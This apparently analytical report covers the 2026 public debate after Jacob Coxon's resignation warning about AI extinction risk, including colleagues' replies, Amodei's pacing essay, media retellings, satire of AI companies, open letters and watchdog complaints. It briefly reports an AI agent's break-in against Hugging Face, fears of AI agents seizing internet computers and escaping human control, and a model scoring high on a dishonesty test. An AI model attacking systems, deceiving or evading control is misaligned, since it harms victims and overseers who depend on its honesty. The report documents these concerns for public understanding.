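One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger said he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. That figure became famous, but Coxon himself gave no probability. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

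In a later post, Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low, as Anthropic had written in its latest Risk Report. He feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. This is consistent with his first post, which was about systems that do not exist yet, but a reader who saw only that post could easily think he was talking about Claude.

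Two more Anthropic researchers backed Coxon. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he meant to keep building, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). On Saturday 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack showed a kind of misbehaviour that could be catastrophic in more capable systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the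 internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
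3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow anything down. The essay states that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei also said he had thought little of the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so the extra time would have been hard to use.

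Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Others thought Amodei had gone too far or not far enough. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown because he thought companies already had good reasons to make their systems safe, and that David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wanted an immediate and indefinite international ban on developing more powerful AI.

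President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. Mint's *Trump doubles down on AI push, speaks to Nvidia CEO* quotes Trump as telling Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax." Trump suggested that the critics were helping China. He also conceded that people would have to be a little careful.

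Huang's position was more nuanced than his best-known line, "Run as fast as you can", which he delivered the next day at a San Francisco conference where Amodei also spoke. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*, a Vietnamese report on the Los Angeles event, says that Huang credited Coxon with courage but thought predictions of doomsday lacked a scientific basis. It also quotes him indirectly as saying that a lab that no longer controls its own work can slow down or stop without waiting for the government. The report notes that Nvidia sells the chips and profits from faster AI development.

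Much of the dispute between Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang was about who should decide when a company holds back, since both men accepted that it sometimes should. Headlines such as *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration* (Abril, 2026) presented it as a quarrel about speed. The two were still arguing weeks later. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Journal report on 2 October that Huang had pressed Amodei at the White House about his warnings.

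By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Coxon had asked researchers to demand different conditions. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, went further and urged those who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies.

### Why this warning spread

The message in Coxon's resignation was not new, so something else must explain its reach. Earlier warnings had come from more senior people, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Anthropic itself had given a similar warning in June, which Isidore (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*. Lichtenberg compares the reach of three resignations on X. Jan Leike's from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from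 Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days and had reached 169 million by 13 September, by paddo's count.

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and become his to keep. A commentary in Fortune (2026) counted this as the main thing in his favour, because nobody could accuse him of trying to raise the value of his own shares. But the sacrifice can't explain how the post took off, because the post already had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published the interview in which he described it, given on the Wednesday. The sacrifice probably helped people to believe him afterwards, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

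There is better support for the idea that confirmation from a colleague still in post helped make the resignation mass news. Hubinger replied within hours, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said his reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". The critic Newport also found the replies from serving staff more shocking than the resignation. Readers can blame a resignation on a grievance, but it is harder to dismiss the person in charge of the work when he says it is not on track. Hubinger's reply had 9.6 million views when the BBC reported on it, more than Leike's resignation got in total. That was still a small fraction of Coxon's views, so many people must have learned of Hubinger's confirmation through the news or not at all.

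Lambert, who writes about AI research and doubts the extinction forecasts, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he says the Hugging Face attack and AI's advances in mathematics then dried out. The timing fits, Coxon and Amodei both cited the attack, and it gave people a real event to picture. But the panic came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and few people outside the industry changed their minds in July. The attack seems to have made people readier to listen, but not to have been enough to start the panic.

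The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" had more than a thousand signatures, some from people far senior to Coxon, but it did not become a topic of everyday conversation, perhaps partly because an option to buy time is much less frightening than a chance that everyone dies. It probably contributed to the September coverage indirectly. It had already put many insiders on record, which made it harder to call Coxon an eccentric, and it gave Amodei the name for his plan.

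The thread was Coxon's first post on X, according to Alberto in *The Singularity Paradox*, so nearly all of his reach must have come from other people and the press. Senator Bernie Sanders posted about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts rapid AI progress, happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Jimmy Kimmel discussed the subject on late-night television, and Damon and the singer Sheryl Crow also commented.

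This last cause has led to an accusation that the whole affair was a campaign. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that before Coxon worked at a lab he had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns, and that he timed his exit with help from its network. Lambert thinks there was some ordinary coordination. He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the post, but rejects the idea of a mass political campaign. Coxon told the Journal that he had consulted others who had left AI companies but made the decision himself, and that nobody could manufacture such a response.

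Preparation may well explain the post's strong first hour, but not the next hundred million views, because the same advocates had promoted earlier warnings with far less success. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a bestselling book on AI extinction, had been making the case for years and said it "never broke containment until now".

Lichtenberg offers two further explanations. The first is that Americans were already angry about data centres, which made them more receptive to the warning. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. But opinion turned in February and March, about when Sharma resigned to little notice, so the anger can't have been enough on its own either. The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true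 claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he is right. Small accidents early on, such as which large account shared the post first, can decide whether a warning gets one million views or a hundred million.

On this evidence, the most likely triggers were wide sharing of the post and quick confirmation by a colleague, which worked because the summer's events had prepared the audience. But this is only one case, and separating the causes properly would take an hour-by-hour trace of how the post spread on X and reached newsrooms.

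A documentary from the same year supports the idea that the audience had changed. Daniel Roher, an Oscar-winning director, released *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* in March 2026 to a mixed reception. "I had anticipated the film to have a bigger impact," he told the Journal. In the week of Coxon's post, friends and relatives began calling to ask what he made of the risks. Soares's book sold more copies on the Wednesday than it usually does in a week, and Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI had more than ten times its usual readers. A few phone calls to a director are thin evidence, and a film in cinemas takes more effort to see than a post on a phone. But in all three cases, new attention to the issue led people to existing material, which reflects a change in the issue's prominence more than in the arguments available.

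### What went missing in the retelling

Coxon's and Hubinger's posts are short and public, so anyone can check the coverage against them. The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline, and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* both reported that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. Many other outlets left this out. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the alarming post at length without the qualification, though it did note that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. The qualification was easy to leave out because Hubinger had put it in a separate post.

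The Greek report in Insider.gr also left it out, and its headline reads that AI "will" kill all humans, although both Hubinger's post and the article itself have "could". The report also seems to attribute Coxon's line about this not being a marketing stunt to Hubinger.

In Turkey, TRT Haber's headline, *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, gives the probability as more than 10% without attributing it to one man's personal estimate. The article makes that clear, but it says people in the industry fear death within ten years, whereas Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away. Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, makes the same change. This error made Coxon sound less alarming than he was, so retelling does not always exaggerate.

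The oddest change appeared in an English-language article, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, which describes the break-in as the misbehaviour of an AI agent "in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face". Amodei's essay, which the article summarises, calls it "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", and someone may have thought the hyphen meant a partnership. Readers would wrongly conclude that Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had helped to run the experiment.

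Fortune (2026) reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That probably overstates the audience, because X counts views, and one person can account for several.

### Did the forecasts get more weight than they deserve?

Some critics thought the press had promoted a minority opinion. The Journal's own article on the panic called the view that AI will lead to human extinction "a fringe opinion among industry experts", and quoted an executive coach who had met about a dozen chief executives that week, none of whom took the threat seriously. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He considers other AI disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, well worth debating, and worries that talk of annihilation will crowd them out. He also thinks that the atmosphere at the labs, especially Anthropic, distorts the judgement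 of their staff, and that they overrate recursive self-improvement, which he expects human and organisational bottlenecks to slow.

The people warning that AI could cause human extinction are hardly on the fringe. Hinton told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual and manageable transition, announced that week that he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI irreversibly and very soon. He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to work on it. The "fringe" label also confuses predicting that AI will kill everyone, which few experts do, with putting the chance at "more than 10%", as Hubinger does. Someone who accepts his estimate can still think that humanity will most likely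 survive.

The critics have a good case against the number. Hubinger did not derive it from a model or a record of past cases, and Axios explains that inside a lab a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside the lab hear it as they would an aircraft's failure rate. Reports that presented it as a measurement made it seem more precise than Hubinger had claimed.

The case against the warning as a whole is weaker, because much of the warning does not depend on the odds of extinction. The break-in happened whatever those odds are, and Amodei based his argument for outside evaluators mainly on that attack and the speed of recent progress. Someone who agrees with Lambert that extinction is too unlikely to discuss could still want an independent team inside OpenAI to check how its models are tested.

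## How satire portrays companies that warn about their own products

Satirists were making fun of AI companies' warnings at least two years before Jacob Coxon resigned. They mock companies whose leaders say the technology might end in catastrophe and then release a stronger version. Most satire about AI safety works by taking a company's stated belief literally and setting it beside what the company does. A satirist might ask, for example, how a firm would word its job adverts if it really thought its product might kill everyone.

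The technique works whether or not AI is dangerous. People who believe the warnings can laugh at a company for building AI anyway, and people who think the warnings are hype can laugh at it for pretending to be scared. Developers can reply that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. The earliest of the four works described here targeted that reply directly.

### Open Asteroid Impact

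On April Fools' Day 2024, a website appeared for a startup that planned to steer asteroids into the Earth and mine them. The name, Open Asteroid Impact, has the same initials as OpenAI. The site's author, who publishes as Linch, was giving out grants for AI safety and biosecurity at the time and had invented the asteroid job to avoid talking about the real one at parties. Explaining the jokes a year later, Linch recalled that a venture capitalist at one party had taken the startup seriously and asked for contact details.

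The startup's supposed mission is asteroid "safety", but it argues that it must hurl rocks at the planet as fast as possible because more dangerous competitors will otherwise do so first. The satire exaggerates an argument that Linch believes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have all used to justify their existence. Replacing software with rocks makes the gap in the argument easy to spot, because readers don't need to know how a model is trained to see that an asteroid thrown by a responsible company would still hit the planet.

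The site also parodies company documents. Its "Responsible Slinging Policy" is named after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and its danger levels are partly borrowed from the anime *One Punch Man*. On the questions page, the company says it no longer gives away its software and instead rents its machines to anyone who pays enough, "For safety." In another answer, it notes that no asteroid redirected by humans has ever killed anyone. Linch meant this as a reminder that the worry is about future systems, so a clean record so far proves little. "Operation Death Star" mocks the idea that building stronger AI does good by waking people up to the danger of stronger AI.

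About 100 real people, including Nate Soares and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, signed the site's open letter, which copies the style of a Center for AI Safety statement on extinction risk.

Linch copied the site's "Bigger, Faster, Safer" section almost word for word from Anthropic's announcement of its Claude 3 models. Parody of a corporate document works only on people who know the document. Practically nobody noticed the copying, even in an audience of AI specialists, so the section just seemed less funny than the rest of the site.

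Linch forgot to switch on visitor tracking, so nobody knows how many people saw the site. The launch post on Twitter got more than 100,000 views and 800 likes, and Eliezer Yudkowsky praised it. A manager at the European Space Agency sent fan mail. This is a good result for a page of in-jokes, but its reach was tiny compared with that of Coxon's thread, and Linch had hoped for more.

The comparison with asteroids also has a weakness, because a reader who expects great benefits and little risk from advanced AI has no reason to accept it. Linch thinks the comparison caught on because everybody understands that throwing space rocks at the Earth is dangerous, but the danger of advanced AI is one of the main points in dispute. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the site's section on independent safety evaluators, published a critique after April Fools' Day arguing that the analogy fails.

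So the site is better at exposing a lazy argument than at showing how large the risk is. Linch seems to accept something like this. In the explanation, Linch grants that it may matter which country builds powerful AI first, and objects only to people who jump from "Yay America!" to American death robots without the steps in between. Linch was also unsure whether satire like this persuades anyone.

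### The Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers

In September 2025, a satirical website called the Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers targeted people who study AI safety. The Verge's *Aligning those who align AI, one satirical website at a time* names Louis Barclay as one of its two founders; the other wished to stay anonymous. Their team had already made The Box, a box for women to wear on dates so that nobody can turn their image into a deepfake. The site was online by 13 September, when Muffett (2025), in *Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers*, recommended it as an "absolutely necessary tool for AI policy experts".

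The Center's satirical home page, *Who aligns the aligners?*, applies the field's goal of alignment to its own researchers. According to the page, they can't even agree on whether a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity or merely enslave and torture it, so the Center plans to absorb every other institute into "one final AI center singularity". The page displays the logos of 31 real organisations, including GovAI and the Center for AI Safety, with an explanation that the Center has no connection with any of them but a design agency thought the logos would look good. A clock counts down to the Center's next prediction of when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

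The founders were exaggerating two habits, starting new institutes and forecasting imminent doom, rather than any single real statement. The jobs page welcomes anyone who lives in the San Francisco Bay Area and believes that AI "will annihilate all humans in the next six months".

People disagreed about what the joke was. Kendra Albert, a machine learning researcher and technology lawyer, told The Verge that it mocked people who had drifted away from real problems, such as biased models and lost jobs, towards "very, very theoretical" risks of an AI takeover. In its subheading, The Verge instead emphasized the tangled ties between safety groups and AI companies. Albert's reading suits the jobs page better than the home page, where the jokes are mostly about duplicated effort and the logos include that of AI Now, an institute known for its work on present harms.

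The founders have given no visitor numbers, but the site probably reached few people outside the field. Some people in the field, including Albert, at first took it for a real organisation, even though the swirling lines in the background spell out "bullshit" after half a minute.

Other jokes circulate only within the group that makes them. The spoof announcement of ACME Alignment Co, for instance, describes a company whose founder quit "ClosedTechni" because it was moving too fast. After failing to align superintelligence with human values, the company decides to align humans with the values of superintelligence, using sleep deprivation and long chats with a language model. Readers can enjoy the spoof fully only if they recognise the research programmes the company abandons.

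### Replacement.ai and its billboards

Replacement.ai was aimed at people on the street. Its makers have never identified themselves, but they clearly had money. SFist's *Fake Satirical Startup Replacement AI Puts Up Haunting Billboards* (2025) traces their posts on X to 25 September 2025 and mentions a billboard in New York's Times Square later that month. By late October there were two billboards on one building in San Francisco's Castro district and another on Lombard Street.

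The most widely shared billboard reads: "Our AI does your daughter's homework. Reads her bedtime stories. Romances her. Deepfakes her." It then assures parents that this is all legal. A childlike drawing shows a child in bed, with robot arms reaching out from under the bed. The billboard advertises HUMBERT, a fictional children's chatbot named after the narrator of *Lolita*. The Decoder's *A parody website mocks the hype and dangers* describes it as a product to "replace humans at every developmental milestone". The other Castro billboard thanks artists for donating their life's work and adds that their generosity has gone "uncompensated lmao".

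The fake company openly says what its creators suspect real companies think. Its website declares humans "no longer necessary" and promises machines that will be better than its readers at every task. This is less of an exaggeration than it looks, because OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Some of the site's lines are real quotes, used without exaggeration. Its top testimonial is Sam Altman's remark that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He said this in 2015, some months before OpenAI existed, so it is weaker evidence of how he thinks as the head of an AI company than a visitor might suppose. Landymore points out in *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard* that the page for artists quotes OpenAI telling the British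 government it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material.

A satirical post on X mocks safety commitments. In it, the company admits that AI can now tell people how to build bioweapons, but says its users have made a "pinky promise" not to build them. This is unfair to the larger developers, which also build filters against such requests, but without filters, a company's terms of use are little more than a promise by its users.

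Many people didn't realise that Replacement.ai was a joke. People in San Francisco had already come to expect provocative advertising from real AI companies. Broke-Ass Stuart's *The AI Billboard Wars in San Francisco* (2025) describes how Artisan, which makes a bot for sales emails, put up posters in December 2024 telling businesses to "Stop Hiring Humans", a slogan designed to make people angry enough to spread the company's name. After that, a poster about a chatbot that romances children seemed only slightly worse. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* cites a Reddit post by someone who took the billboard at face value, and Landymore writes that many Reddit users missed the joke.

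Someone who misses the joke may be more alarmed than someone who gets it, and the satirists might not mind that. But that person is alarmed about a product that doesn't exist, and may feel cheated on learning the truth.

The campaign's reach is hard to estimate because its makers released no figures. The influencer Matt Bernstein made the billboard famous with a viral post on X, and it then spread to Reddit and the technology press. Visitors who dig through the site eventually find a pre-filled form for writing to their elected representatives about unsafe AI development. Gazetteer SF's reporter found this a let-down after such an elaborate set-up.

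The site covers children, jobs, copyright and the end of the world, so people with quite different worries can adopt it. The Decoder argued that the real risks are already here, though it conceded that the campaign looks like a warning about far-off superintelligence.

A company can also use the same device to sell AI. Abby Connect, which provides virtual receptionists, put up satirical billboards in San Francisco for an invented "AI parenting" system that would "Calibrate your children in real time". Its chief executive, Nathan Strum, told Broke-Ass Stuart that he chose the subject because it was ridiculous but almost believable. The campaign promotes Abby Connect and the company's four principles for responsible AI.

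### Saturday Night Live's two Amodeis

*Saturday Night Live*, NBC's comedy show, took up the subject in its season premiere on 26 September 2026, less than three weeks after Coxon's thread. Jane Wickline played Dario Amodei on Weekend Update, the show's mock news bulletin.

Wickline's Amodei has two personalities. 凤凰网's *美综艺节目恶搞Anthropic CEO* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, describes one as media-trained and the other as frighteningly unrestrained. When the presenter Michael Che asks about the benefits of AI, the two begin to argue. The media-trained one wants to finish the answer and leave, but the other can't. At one point Wickline, as Amodei, cries out that AI is the devil and that he created it.

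*SNL Roasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler* (Strange, 2026) describes a sketch in which Amodei begs the public to stop the AI he is building, until an evil inner voice interrupts and tells him to lie to them. Strange compares this voice to Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*. The sketch draws on Amodei's repeated warnings, most recently in his September essay, and presents the conflict between his beliefs and his conduct as an argument within one person.

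The sketch certainly had a larger audience than the three websites, but the available figures only set an upper limit on its broadcast audience. TheWrap's *Inde Navarrette's 'SNL' Episode Hits Season High of 5.2 Million Viewers* reports that the 31 October episode was the most watched of the season so far, so fewer than 5.2 million people saw the premiere when it first aired on NBC. NBC scheduled a repeat for 17 October, according to American Songwriter's *Is 'Saturday Night Live' New Tonight (October 17, 2026)?* (2026). More people may have seen the sketch as a clip. Clips from the 31 October episode reached 325 million views across five platforms within days, also a season high, but that total covers a whole episode rather than one sketch.

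Even if only a few million people watched the Saturday night comedy show, they would be a different audience from Open Asteroid Impact's. Most visitors to that site already cared about AI, while the show's viewers had tuned in for its host, the basketball player Jalen Brunson, or out of habit.

### One sketch, two conclusions

The next day, two writers drew nearly opposite lessons from the sketch. Strange concluded that "the public is no longer buying the AI doom marketing" from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a version of the marketing charge, the claim that companies warn of danger to make their products seem powerful. He also mentions a related suspicion that the leading companies want regulation to squeeze out smaller rivals and free models. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei portrayed on Saturday Night Live amid rising concern*, saw the parody as a sign that worries about AI had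 entered the mainstream.

Neither conclusion rests on evidence about viewers. A sketch is mainly evidence of what its writers expected an audience to recognise, and these writers expected millions of people to follow a joke about the head of a company that many would not have heard of a year earlier. That gives Combs some support, at least if "mainstream" means that people know about the worry, but it doesn't show that they share it.

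Strange's conclusion fits less well with his own description of the sketch. If the joke were that Amodei exaggerates the danger as a sales pitch, the hidden truth would be that AI is harmless, and the evil voice would urge him to make it sound scarier. In Strange's description, Amodei instead wants to beg for help and the voice tells him to lie, which suggests that the danger in the joke is real and the sales pitch is the reassurance.

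Viewers can still take the sketch the other way. A stammering man who can't keep his story straight looks untrustworthy, whichever half of the story is true. 凤凰网 reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a long-standing critic of predictions of doom, replied to a clip on X with a row of laughing faces, so he presumably didn't think the sketch hurt his side.

### What research says about the effects of satire

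No published study appears to have measured how satire about AI safety affects its audience. The closest evidence comes from research on political comedy, and it fits the split over the Amodei sketch rather well.

In *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam studied how 332 people understood *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a blustering right-wing pundit. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to report that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to see satire. Conservatives were also more likely to think that Colbert himself disliked liberalism.

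If the same thing happens with AI, viewers who think the companies are exaggerating and viewers who are frightened would both assume that *Saturday Night Live*'s writers agree with them. This guess is based on another subject and may not hold for AI, because American attitudes to AI don't divide as neatly by party as attitudes to Colbert's character did, and Wickline's performance is more obviously a joke than his was.

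A second problem for satirists is that audiences can enjoy a joke and then dismiss its point. *All Joking Aside* (Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne, 2007) examined this in experiments where students read messages based on the stand-up comedy of Chris Rock and Bill Maher. Readers mentally argued less with a funny message, which should make it more persuasive, but they also discounted it as just a joke. The study also found some evidence of a "sleeper effect", in which a message gains influence later, perhaps because people remember the point and forget why they dismissed it.

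This makes Replacement.ai's dull form look more sensible than it did to the Gazetteer SF reporter. A serious request at the end shows visitors that the makers mean what they say, which could make the message harder to discount. Nobody has tested whether it did, and the makers haven't published how many people sent a letter.

*How Satirical News Impacts Affective Responses, Learning, and Persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022), a meta-analysis combining the results of earlier studies, suggests that satirical news usually persuades people only modestly, if at all. Burgers and Brugman treated the three outcomes separately because a programme can amuse people without teaching them anything, or teach them something without changing their opinions. They also had to account for what each study compared satire with, since satire may teach more than no news at all but no more than an ordinary report.

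An earlier meta-analysis, *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (2018) by Walter, Cody and colleagues, covered humour of all kinds, including humour in advertising. It combined 89 studies with more than 20,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.13 between humour and persuasion, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences in how persuaded people were. The effect was strongest at moderate levels of humour.

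Small averages can hide larger effects in particular cases, and two studies come closer to the works described here.

*The Fey Effect* (Baumgartner, Morris and Walth, 2012) examined Tina Fey's impersonation of Sarah Palin, the 2008 Republican vice-presidential candidate, on *Saturday Night Live*. Young adults who had seen Fey's spoof of the vice-presidential debate were more likely to disapprove of Palin's selection than those who had followed the debate in other ways. The difference was largest among Republicans and independents. The researchers did not assign anyone to watch the spoof, so part of the difference may reflect who chose to watch it.

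This suggests that the sketch could have damaged Amodei's reputation without changing what viewers think about AI. Through the messenger effect, that damage could still lead viewers to discount his next essay, whatever evidence it contains.

In the other case, Colbert set up a real political fundraising committee, a "super PAC", in 2011 to mock the rules that allowed it. In *Stephen Colbert's Civics Lesson*, Hardy, Gottfried and colleagues (2014) found in a telephone survey that people who watched his show knew more about campaign finance, and that this link was stronger than for other news sources they examined. A fake AI company could perhaps teach visitors about voluntary safety policies in a similar way. But Colbert returned to his committee over many months, whereas most people who saw the Replacement.ai billboard probably looked at it once, on a phone.

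In an inexpensive experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to watch the Amodei sketch, a serious interview with Amodei or an unrelated comedy clip, then ask them how dangerous they think AI is, whether they believe Anthropic's warnings, and what they think the sketch's writers meant. Asking again a month later would test for a sleeper effect. The question about the writers would help most in settling the disagreement between Strange and Combs, because average opinion might not change if half the audience took the sketch as proof of hype and half as proof of danger.

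## How open letters, watchdog sites, boycotts and paid campaigns work

Replacement.ai has one serious request, a form letter to politicians, hidden deep in its satire, whereas campaigners open with their requests. They want people to sign a statement, distrust a company, cancel a subscription or vote for a candidate. They advertise their progress in signatures, grades, cancellations and dollars, and some of these figures are much more reliable than others.

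### Three open letters

Open letters get attention mainly because of who signs them. The text is short and seldom contains news, so reporters write about the signatories and any unexpected combinations among them.

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the big letters in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a halt if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading lab paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The Decoder later judged that the letter had made headlines and started a debate but had not affected the industry's pace.

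The letter's demand was specific enough that anyone could see it was not met. It is much harder to tell whether the letter had subtler effects, such as making politicians take the subject seriously, because ChatGPT was becoming famous in the same months.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach and published a single sentence, stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no specific demands. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, but so did Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By November the White House had secured voluntary commitments from AI companies and Britain had held the Bletchley summit, and campaigners can reasonably say that the statement helped. But the White House had called in the heads of several AI companies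 in early May, before the statement appeared, so some of this would probably have happened anyway.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a far more demanding statement than its earlier letter. Signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities on the first day, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. That evening the institute advertised more than 15,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety later put the total at over 50,000. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) suspected that the total included sign-ups from the petition site Eko, and that Eko checked names less strictly.

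The range of names matters more than the total, because a demand is hard to dismiss as partisan when both Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, support it. But the United States has not adopted a ban. When Amodei called for a slower pace eleven months later, he said he did not mean halting training.

### What a developer's signature is worth

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the sentence about extinction but not the call for a ban.

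Their signatures in 2023 made the warning more credible. The head of a lab knows the technology and seems to have little to gain by calling it dangerous, so it was hard to dismiss the statement as the fears of people who don't understand AI. Signing also lets critics quote the statement back at the three men.

But the same signatures helped people who make the marketing charge, because signing cost the three men nothing and they went on building.

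Readers can weigh a signature by what the signatory would lose if the demand succeeded. The 2023 sentence contained no demand, so signing it is weak evidence of sincerity, though it isn't evidence of insincerity either. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter that Amodei signed, is harder to judge. A slowdown would cost Anthropic money, but the letter asked only for government support for the tools to carry one out. A slowdown that binds every lab would also cost each of them much less than pausing alone, so a chief executive can sincerely want a collective slowdown and still refuse to pause alone.

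### How watchdogs document a broken promise

Watchdog groups depend less on famous supporters. They save a dated copy of a company's promise, wait for a new model, and compare the promise with what the company publishes at launch. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, does a lot of this work. In February 2025 it rated companies on the safety frameworks they had promised at the Seoul summit, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. It now logs changes and alleged violations on a site called Watchtower.

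The group's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how the method works. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards on a model that poses a high cybersecurity risk, to keep it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. In its safety report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project looked for the safeguards and concluded that OpenAI had not put them in place. Gallagher, writing about the group's findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard.

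OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said this model had not shown that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that they didn't look ambiguous to him.

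The wording mattered because California's law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune later changed the headline on Nolan's story to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and it moved the company's denial higher up.

The Midas Project has the stronger argument on procedure. If OpenAI thought its rule was unclear, it could have rewritten the rule before the launch instead of explaining it in the launch documents. But even a clear win for the Midas Project would prove only that OpenAI had failed to follow its own plan, not that the model was dangerous.

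It is easier to show that a company broke a promise when the promise includes a number. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher writes that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

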